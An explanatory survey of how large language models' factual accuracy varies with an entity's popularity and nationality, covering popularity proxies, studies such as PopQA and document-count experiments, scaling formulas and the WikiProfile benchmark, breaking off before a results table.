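# Popularity and nationality bias in factual question answering by large language models

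## What popularity bias and nationality bias mean, and how they are measured

Many people now ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, factual questions they once put to a search engine. Popularity bias means that a model answers more accurately about well-known people, places and works than about obscure ones, and that some of its wrong answers name something better known than the correct answer. Nationality bias means that a model's accuracy varies with the country a question is about, or that the model assumes a country nobody mentioned. The two are easy to confuse because the countries that produce the most text also have the most people who are famous in that text.

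### How a model answers from memory

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When asked who directed a film, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It doesn't look anything up, so it can only use what is already stored in its parameters, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) calls parametric knowledge. Researchers call this task closed-book question answering. The facts tested usually consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person. The question gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

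Training text mentions some entities far more often than others. An entity is any particular person, place, organisation, work or product, and news, books and social media are mostly about prominent ones, according to *Machine Knowledge* (2020). As a result, the number of mentions per entity roughly follows a power law. In its simplest form, known as Zipf's law, the entity ranked k-th gets 1/k as many mentions as the one ranked first. If the top entity has a million mentions, the 1,000th has a thousand and the 100,000th has ten. The many entities with few mentions make up the long tail. Readers' attention is just as uneven. About 41,000 rivers have an English Wikipedia article, and 81 of them drew a third of all river page views in 2024, according to *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026).

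Training passes this inequality on to the model. According to Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, each appearance of a fact shifts the model's parameters towards it, so the expected shift is proportional to p(f), the share of the text that states fact f. This simplifies a little, because further repetitions have little effect once a model predicts a fact well. A rare fact produces few shifts, and later text about other things can undo them. Badhe and colleagues add that training rewards good prediction, which is not the same as truth. When a fact is rare, training often penalises the model less for predicting a generic continuation, such as a common name or a typical occupation, than for trying to predict the right one. Both points fit the finding that accuracy rises with how often the text mentions a subject.

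Other question formats test other abilities. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The wrong options also affect the result, since a plausible one can lead the model to miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In retrieval, a search system fetches documents and supplies them with the question. An error may then come from the search, from misreading the documents, or from the model relying on what it learned in training instead of the documents. "Open-domain" question answering covers questions on any subject, without a supplied passage that contains the answer.

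A model's token probabilities also give a measure of its confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, use the average probability of the tokens in the answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so of a hundred answers given with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be correct. If only fifty are, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model can have a low expected calibration error and still be badly overconfident when its answer is a famous name.

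### Four effects

A popularity gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between questions about well-known entities and questions about little-known ones. For example, a model has a popularity gap if it correctly names the birthplaces of 90 out of 100 famous film directors but only 30 out of 100 obscure ones.

A famous substitute is a wrong answer that names a well-known person instead of the obscure correct one. For example, a model asked who wrote the music for a forgotten Italian western might answer Ennio Morricone when the actual composer is little known. A model could have a large popularity gap without producing any famous substitutes if its errors on obscure subjects were refusals or random names.

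If a model places 80 of 100 Dutch poets in the right town but only 55 of 100 Bolivian poets, it has a nationality gap. The gap alone doesn't reveal its cause, since the Bolivian poets may simply be less well known. The wrong answers may or may not also favour particular places. *NameBERT* (2026) checks accuracy by the origin of the correct name and, separately, whether the wrong names favour another origin, as when an English name replaces a Japanese one.

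Finally, someone asks how old a person must be to buy alcohol, without naming a country. The model replies "twenty-one," which is the law in the United States. Its assumption that the question is about the United States is a national default. A model can make this assumption without lacking knowledge, since the same model may give the German and Japanese rules correctly when asked about those countries.

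A nationality cue helps to test for the last two effects. It is a word, name, language or description of the user that suggests a country without changing the correct answer. For example, a logic puzzle has the same solution if its characters are renamed from Anna and Ben to Haruto and Yui. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses names from seven nationality groups in this way, with the letters X and Y as a neutral baseline. To test for a default, the tester might write the alcohol question in British spelling and check whether the model assumes a different country.

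That benchmark counts an "uncertain" reply as incorrect, so a gap in accuracy between names can arise because the model declines to answer more often for some of them. Results therefore need to report refusals and errors separately.

### Standing in for fame

Researchers cannot measure fame directly, so each study uses a numerical proxy, commonly taken from Wikipedia, Wikidata (the structured database linked to Wikipedia), web search or the training text.

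| Stand-in | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | How often readers open an article | Fame in other language editions |
| Wikidata sitelinks | Language editions that have an article | How much anyone reads or writes about the entity |
| Links or statements in a database | Recorded relations to other entities | How often text repeats them |
| Search hits | Web pages that contain a name | Which bearer of the name the page is about |
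| Counts in training text | Mentions the model learned from | Pronouns and nicknames; also any model with unpublished training text |

Page views are the most common measure of popularity, partly because they are free and do not depend on any one model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses them instead of counting mentions because matching names to entities across billions of words takes massive computation, and because the training text of GPT-3, one of the models it tested, was not public. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, needed a single measure for 22 models from different makers.

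Researchers often use the Spearman correlation to measure how closely two proxies for popularity agree. They rank the same entities by each proxy and compare the rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give -1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. Without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of entities and d is the difference between an entity's two ranks. For example, if two lists rank five rivers in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, ρ is 0.9. Because ρ depends only on order, it suits page views, where the top entry can have thousands of times as many as the middle one, but it doesn't measure how large a difference is.

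Different measures of popularity often agree only weakly. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.35 between page views and how often a name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia text. Page views correlate at only 0.24 with the number of relations pointing to an entity in a database of facts. English and Chinese page views correlate at about 0.6 for rivers and for car models but at 0.16 for natural disasters. Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the measures are not interchangeable.

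Pretraining exposure, the number of times a model's training text mentions an entity, should affect the model most. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could count it because the makers of the OLMo models publish all their training text, some 7.4 trillion tokens. Exposure and page views had an average Spearman correlation of 0.76, which probably overstates how closely they are related, because the sample held only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type. The correlation was 0.10 among the least mentioned entities and 0.41 among the most mentioned. Some drop is expected within any narrow range, but the difference between the two groups suggests that page views are an especially poor measure of exposure for rarely mentioned entities. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at the end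 of 2024, when the training text ends, because a place like Greenland can become much more famous afterwards.

Mentions of an entity are hard to count because a text can refer to it in several ways. The Buffalo Bills, an American football team, also appear as "the Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team". A search for the full name misses those mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels each mention in English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to, using hyperlinks and software that resolves names and pronouns. This method is much more exact, but the paper applied it to 3.6 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data.

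Shared names cause errors in nearly every measure, especially for rare entities. English Wikipedia lists eight Colorado Rivers. If a question is about the Argentine one but doesn't specify which, a model may describe the American one, and the scorer will record a lack of knowledge when the problem was an ambiguous question. Search hit counts for a person with a common name also include other people with that name. If common names are more frequent in one country than another, these errors distort comparisons between nationalities.

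Studies also differ in which entity's popularity they measure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the popularity of the question's subject, which is known before the model answers. Ni and colleagues also measure the popularity of the answer and count the documents that mention the subject and answer together. This joint count comes closest to measuring the popularity of the fact itself. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and gives the example of a famous bridge that may appear in thousands of texts, only a few of which give its opening year.

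### Comparing, changing and matching

The simplest design sorts questions into groups and compares accuracy. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, did this with existing test questions, grouping them by the gender, nationality and profession of the person involved. It is cheap and uses questions people really ask. The trouble is that the groups differ in more than their label. Here is an invented case with a hundred people from each of two countries:

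| | Famous people | Obscure people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 72 of 90 right (80%) | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 74% |
| Country B | 9 of 10 right (90%) | 27 of 90 right (30%) | 36% |

The model does better on country B at both levels of fame, but country B's overall score is 38 points lower because the totals mostly reflect how many famous people each list contains. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Gor and colleagues warn of it for gender and profession. A plain comparison of countries therefore cannot separate the effects of fame and nationality. It can exaggerate a nationality gap, create the appearance of one, or hide one that runs the other way.

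Researchers can try to control for fame statistically by estimating the effect of nationality among people of similar measured fame. This adjusts only for factors that were measured, a caveat that *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) makes about its own controls. Profession, period and type of question could all differ between countries. Small groups also make gaps hard to detect. If a test set has a dozen questions about Bolivians, finding no significant gap is weak evidence that there is none.

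Changing one feature of a question while keeping the rest fixed gives stronger evidence about causes. Abdallah and colleagues keep a multiple-choice question and its correct answer, and replace only the wrong options with more famous or less famous ones. Swapping the names in a logic puzzle works the same way. But a change rarely alters only one thing, since a world-famous wrong option may also be less plausible and therefore easier to rule out. The method suits cues and answer options better than questions about real people, because changing Marie Curie's nationality, for example, would also change other facts about her life.

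For real people, the best available design is matching. For each Bolivian poet, the researcher finds a Dutch poet with about the same fame score, drops everyone without a partner, and compares the pairs. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) matches authors this way on search hits, but for race and gender instead of nationality. A gap that remains after matching cannot come from the fame the researcher measured, though it may still come from fame the researcher missed. If two poets are matched on readers worldwide, the one read mainly in Spanish will have fewer mentions in a mostly English training text, so a difference in exposure will look like an effect of nationality. Matching also discards the most famous people from the better-documented country, so the result applies to poets in the middle of the fame range, not to poets in general.

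### When an unequal result is a bias

A model trained on ten sentences about one mayor and ten thousand about another will learn less about the first. Much of what looks like nationality bias may come from such differences in coverage. Braslavski and colleagues collected 3,706 natural disasters with English Wikipedia articles, and Wikidata places 88 of them in Africa, a number that reflects record-keeping as much as where disasters happen. This explanation doesn't help a person in La Paz who gets a wrong answer, but it does affect the remedy. More text or a search can fill a gap in the records, but won't necessarily fix a model that treats two equally documented people differently.

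A model is biased when its answers depend on something irrelevant to which answer is correct. Examples are a gap in accuracy between nationalities that remains among people with equal exposure, and a change in accuracy caused by swapping a name in a logic puzzle.

Substituting a famous name for the right one is harder to classify as bias, because guessing is sometimes sensible. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found models giving the most common answer where few answers are possible, such as red when the question asks for a colour. Well-known film composers have scored more films than unknown ones, so a model with no other information is more likely to be right if it names a well-known one. The guess is fairly called biased when the model can produce the right name but still gives the famous one, or when it states the guess as confidently as a fact it has learned. Similarly, an American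 answer to a question in English with no other clue may reflect where most such questions come from, though the model could name the country in a few words. If the user has mentioned living in Dublin and the model still gives the American drinking age of twenty-one, this explanation no longer applies.

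## Accuracy and how often a subject appears in training text

In late 2022, two groups of researchers independently measured the popularity gap on a large scale. One counted documents in the training text, and the other wrote thousands of new questions and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Both found a large gap. Most of the debate since then has been about how much of the gap is due to how often subjects appear in training text, and how much of it disappears in larger models.

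### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many documents in a model's training text could have taught it the answer to a question. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, since a text with both names often states how they are related.

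To find these documents they used entity linking, in which software finds names in a text and identifies the entity each one refers to. They ran it over five collections of training text totaling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then linked the entities in two standard question sets, TriviaQA (from quizzes) and Natural Questions (from Google searches). If a question mentioned several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They dropped questions with no matching document because a count of zero probably meant that the linking had failed. That is reasonable, but it excludes the rarest cases from the results.

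The main models were two open families, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question, and a reply had to match an accepted answer exactly. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. The same patterns appeared with GPT-Neo and on the Natural Questions dataset.

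The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no use. Random errors of this kind blur the relationship between document counts and accuracy but are unlikely to create one.

A more serious worry is that questions about rare things might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to Natural Questions, and people did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores show that the rare questions are not harder to understand, but not whether the facts are harder to learn. A second, more telling check counted documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer. Each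 count predicts accuracy across the whole set, but neither does among questions where the two appear together in fewer than five documents. Frequent separate mentions therefore did not help the models much if the training text rarely connected the two names.

### Removing documents and training again

A correlation could come from something else that rare questions have in common, so Kandpal and colleagues changed the training text. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on). They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

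The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two differed little on questions that had few, because the first model could seldom answer those either. This is good evidence that training on relevant documents causes higher accuracy. However, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, so a little of the drop was not caused by deleting those particular documents. Cutting thousands of documents to zero also reveals little about the effect of going from five documents to fifty, which matters most for obscure people.

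In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a finer version of this experiment on OLMo 2, whose makers also publish saved copies of the model from different points in training. They picked facts that a model first got right after a particular short stretch of training, edited the text for that stretch, and repeated the training from the same starting point. They did this at two points in training for each of two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and repeated every run five times.

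Replacing the documents that mentioned both subject and answer (between 0.5% and 4.7% of the text in that stretch) lowered accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document mentioning either the subject or the answer, which made up 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the drop was not just a result of the models getting worse in general. Moving documents that mentioned both subject and answer into an earlier stretch made the models learn the facts sooner.

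Much of the model's accuracy remained after the paired documents were removed. The edits covered only one stretch of training, so the model may have already learned some of the associations from earlier text. It may also have connected the two entities through a third. The test was fairly easy too, because the model only had to rank the right answer above the other candidates on a list. A vague association is enough for that, while an open question usually requires the exact name.

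*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) removed every training document labelled as supporting any of 50 facts and retrained the model, and accuracy fell by only 9 points. The documents that mattered most to the retrained model were largely different ones. Some of them showed what kind of answer a relation takes without stating the fact in question. The sample is small, but together with the OLMo 2 experiments, the result suggests that the number of documents naming both entities is only a rough measure of what a model has had the chance to learn. Text about the subject in general also seems to help, which may partly explain why the subject's popularity alone predicts accuracy as well as it does, even though it ignores the answer.

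Frequency also affects how easily a false statement can change a model's answer. Gottesman and colleagues gave models trained on their labelled Wikipedia text a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had them complete a sentence about the capital. The models were most likely to repeat the false answer when the correct pair (in this example, France and Paris) had rarely appeared together in training. Early in training, they repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the text, false statements had little effect on their answers about pairs that had appeared often.

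### PopQA and its page views

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the other study from 2022, uses the monthly page views of a question's subject instead of document counts. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,282 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, because well-known subjects dominated the existing test sets.

The researchers took facts from Wikidata covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or place of birth, a film's director and a country's capital. They wrote one question template for each relation ("Who was the director of [subject]?") and filled in the subject. Any answer that Wikidata lists for the question counted as correct.

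PopQA draws its facts from Wikidata, and a fact's chance of selection rises with the logarithm of how often its subject's name appears in a sample of web text, up to a limit of 2,000 facts per relation. An even sample would have contained too few famous subjects to study, because nearly everything in Wikidata is obscure. This weighting was sensible for comparing levels of fame, but a model's overall score has no meaning outside PopQA, because a figure such as GPT-3's 35% is an average over a mix of famous and obscure subjects that the researchers chose.

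The ten models tested included the GPT-Neo family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the later GPT-3 version, davinci-003, and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. A weak model gets most questions wrong whoever they are about, which leaves little room for a gap between famous and obscure subjects. The gap is larger in better models because they improved first on the famous subjects.

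On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy rose only slightly with model size. GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and davinci-003 got 19%. But on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 views a month, accuracy rose steadily with size.

For one relation, the country something is in, accuracy showed no trend with popularity. The models did well at every level, which the researchers attributed to clues in the names. A model can infer that a village with a Polish name is probably in Poland without having read about the village. Such clues also make it risky to mix relations when comparing groups of people, since a group with more guessable questions will look better known than it is. The scoring was also lenient, counting a reply as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

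The PopQA results suggested that larger models might still do poorly on rare subjects, and Kandpal and colleagues had already made a similar point by extrapolation. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training text, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model of more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM (the paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, 10^15). Neither estimate is reliable. Both groups also found that supplying documents with the question helped most on rare subjects.

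### What newer models know about obscure subjects

Models have become better at obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li published in April 2026 and later extended, tests 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier contains questions that almost any model can answer. The hardest includes questions about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, for which the model must name both the person's field and a real paper, system, institution or co-author.

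Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. The gain depended heavily on the tier:

| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Extra size helped most with facts of medium difficulty. It helped little with the easiest facts, which small models already knew, or with the hardest, which were too difficult for all the models used in the fit. The PopQA finding is consistent with this if its least popular questions were still too hard for the models of 2022. The strongest models of 2026 can answer harder questions. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth tier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% (46% when it reasoned before answering). Even on the seventh tier,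 the leading models scored between 22% and 28%, although Li thinks some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

Li picked questions using measures of popularity but assigned them to these tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. A fourth-tier question, for example, is one that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered and one with 32 billion did not. He also discarded about 15% of the questions because a weaker reference model had answered them when a stronger one had not. Some of the rise in accuracy with model size is therefore built into the tiers, and a high tier means that few models know the answer, not necessarily that few people have heard of the subject. Refusals also complicate comparisons between models because they score zero. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to the newer versions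 declining to answer more often.

Li's most useful result for the popularity gap may be that newer models showed no clear improvement on facts over older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On many reasoning tests, by contrast, a small new model can match a much larger old one. Better training methods have not yet provided an easy way to fit more obscure facts into the same number of parameters.

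Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave a model the name of an entity instead of fixed questions and asked it to list every fact it could. They then checked the list against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support. Recall here is the share of the facts in the sources that the model mentioned. A model that states only one true fact has perfect precision but almost no recall.

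A June 2026 study compared three levels of popularity, measured by how many statements Wikidata holds about an entity, with 200 entities at each level. The low group had fewer than 20 statements per entity, the middle group 20 to 49, and the high group at least 50. Only about 5% of the entities in the larger set the study sampled from have 50 or more.

| Model | Score | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
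| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 included far fewer of the available facts about obscure entities, but the facts it gave were nearly as reliable as those for popular ones. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower on both measures outside the most popular group, so a reader would get less information and a larger share of it would be unsupported. Llama 4 Scout produced so little about anything that popularity made no visible difference. Ordinary question sets can miss these patterns because a direct question pushes a model towards a guess, while an open-ended prompt lets it produce less text about subjects it has little information on.

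The differences between the low and middle groups are too small to tell us much. Each score is based on 1,000 judged statements, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for a recall near 0.25, and somewhat more in practice because several statements concern the same entity. DeepSeek's rise from 0.264 to 0.277 could easily be chance, but the increase of eight to ten points in the high group is unlikely to be.

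The instructions are a bigger obstacle to reading the jump as a difference in knowledge. They suggested that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones perhaps 5 or 10. A model that followed them would list fewer facts about an obscure person even if it had learned many, and its recall would fall. The wording does affect recall: when Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers in a separate test, GPT-5.4's recall moved between about 21% and 27%. The choice of entities creates a bias in the other direction. They all had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more Wikidata statements, and had passed a screening for informativeness. The "low" group is therefore obscure only by Wikipedia's standards, and a sample of more obscure subjects would probably show a wider gap.

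### A formula for size and frequency

If both size and frequency raise accuracy, it would be useful to know how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, proposed a formula for this:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Quality is a score from 0 to 1, and P is the model's parameter count in billions. S represents how often the training text deals with a topic, estimated by counting the scholarly works on it in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The fitted values α = 1.48 and β = 0.46 weight the two factors, and γ = −5.19 sets the curve's position. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for very negative inputs, through 0.5 at zero, to near 1 for large positive inputs.

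Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", with 8.6 million works, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service looked up every reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications. The quality score multiplies how closely the reference matched a real publication by a rating of its relevance to the topic. Matthew Smith co-founded the checking service, which is a conflict of interest, but the raw data are public and the service agreed with human reviewers in 94% of cases. All its errors in that comparison were failures to confirm real papers.

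The researchers explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store many more facts than it has independent internal directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Whenever the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up traces of others. The signal is the strength with which training has stored the fact, and it grows with the fact's frequency f, say as f^b. The noise is the overlap, which for N directions is typically about 1/√N and so shrinks as the model grows. The model recalls a fact if the signal is stronger than the noise:

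f^b > 1/√N

If frequencies follow a power law, the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a. Leaving out constants, the condition then holds for every fact up to rank k = N^(1/(2ab)). The number of facts recalled is therefore a power of N, and through N a power of the model's size. A similar argument makes it a power of S. Taking logarithms turns the product of these two powers into the sum α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S. The sigmoid is an extra assumption that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues describe this account as a motivation for the formula, and their data would also fit other explanations.

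Near the middle of the curve, a straight line is a good approximation, so the trade-off between model size and topic rarity can be estimated from two slopes. In separate straight-line fits, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters (among Meta's Llama models) and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in a topic's literature. If one topic has 100,000 works and another has 1,000, the difference is two tenfold steps, so the expected loss in quality on the rarer topic is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. Offsetting that loss takes 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73 of a tenfold increase in parameters, and 10^0.73 is a little over 5. A model about five times as large should therefore do as well on the rarer topic as the smaller model does on the more common one.

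The sigmoid gives a similar result. It predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters has a quality of 0.52 on the common topic and 0.30 on the rare one. To reach 0.52 on the rare topic, a model would need about 420 billion parameters, or 4.2 times as many.

Making a model four or five times larger compensates for only a hundredfold difference in the number of works on a topic, and real topics differ by much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, with 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. These figures are roughly twenty to thirty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

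The researchers fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Across 384 combinations of model and topic, it accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. The remaining 40% includes large differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 with 8 billion, answering without a reasoning step, averaged 0.05. Of all 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more literature, and the median Spearman correlation was 0.55.

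The weakest part of the formula is S, the size of a topic's literature, because a larger literature gives the model both more text about the topic and more references to choose from. Any ten references would do, so on "energy" a model can pick ten widely cited papers, while on a topic with 32 works it has to name almost a third of them. The formula therefore does not isolate the effect of how often the training text mentions a particular fact. It is also based only on observational data, and its coefficients might differ for other kinds of facts, such as birthplaces or film directors.

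A second result avoids some of this difficulty. The references that smaller models got right were mostly to highly cited papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models also got less cited papers right, as expected if models first learn the facts that appear most often in training text.

Where accuracy was lowest, the models filled in a template instead of recalling references. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

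### Which names a model treats as famous

None of these studies of newer models counted mentions in the models' training text. Mozafari and colleagues had such counts for 2,000 entities in the training text of the OLMo 3 models. They used the counts to test whether the models' judgments of how famous an entity is match how often it appears in that text, which is a simpler test than one of factual knowledge.

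A model was given two entities of the same type and asked which was more popular. Each comparison was repeated three times, and the majority answers were treated as wins and losses and converted into a ranking, much as in chess ratings. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these rankings and the number of times the entities are mentioned in the training text, averaged over people, locations, organisations, art and products.

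| Ranking by | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's judgements follow its training text slightly more closely than page views do, while the smaller model's follow it slightly less closely. But the correlations in the first column are all inflated, because the sample has nothing from the middle of the range. A ranking that put all the famous entities above all the obscure ones, and ordered each half at random, would have a correlation of 0.75.

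The other two columns are more informative because they leave out that easy distinction. Within each half, both models predict which entities appear more often in their training text better than page views do, and they can still do so weakly among rarely mentioned entities. Page views are a poor measure of frequency among those entities, so flat accuracy at the unpopular end of PopQA and similar tests may partly reflect the measure rather than the models.

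The study supports a link between how often entities appear in training text and how famous the models judge them to be. It does not show that the models answer more accurately about entities they have seen more often, because it included no factual questions about them. Abdallah and colleagues have indirect evidence for the same link in models whose training text is secret. For each of 22 models, they averaged the log-probability of the tokens in an entity's name, presented on its own, and compared this with page views. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Names made of ordinary words may score well regardless of how well known the entity is, so the measure is only a rough indication of familiarity.

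*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how models can give wrong answers when their training text mentions some countries more often than others. The test questions have the form "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is far larger, but OLMo 2's training text mentions France about three times as often. The researchers trained small models (163 million parameters) from scratch on ordinary text plus some worked comparisons, and tracked their answers throughout training. At first the models tended to pick whichever country they had read about more. Later they favoured whichever came first, or last, in the question. They learned to compare the countries' areas only if the text included enough worked comparisons.

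Chan and colleagues then selected the ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for the more familiar name became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the worked examples too. The models also learned the correct method sooner. This is direct evidence that the skew in the text causes the preference, although balancing the countries also changes what the text is about, for instance by cutting coverage of American politics.

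OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters went through similar phases when trained on natural text alone. At its first public checkpoint, mention counts were the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Eight of those asked for the smaller, poorer or otherwise lesser item, where the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer. The preference faded as training went on. But the small models, whose accuracy the researchers checked pair by pair, still did better late in training when the right answer was the name they had seen more often.

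## Rare facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can get a question about an obscure person wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. Both Kandpal and colleagues and *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that accuracy rises with frequency, but they scored only whether answers were right, so their results fit either explanation. Researchers have usually assumed that the rare facts are missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases with a benchmark called WikiProfile. They call storing a fact "encoding" and producing it when asked "recall".

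### How WikiProfile works

The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that link a subject to an object mentioned later in the text. One such fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Gemini also wrote the questions and searched the web to remove any with more than one right answer. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

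Two of the ten prompts test encoding, or whether the model has stored the fact. The first gives the model the article's text up to the word "bassist", which it must continue. The second gives it the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both resemble what the model saw in training, so they are the prompts most likely to make it produce a fact it has stored.

Four questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object (which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others?), and two reverse questions ask for the subject (which band did Bobby Paterson form with them?). In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

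Each model answered every question eight times. A question's score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out partly right or unclear replies, and a score above 0.5 is a pass. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. The models took these questions with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate text before answering. Encoding was always tested without it. Every fact then falls into one of five profiles, shown here as percentages for four of the 13 models:

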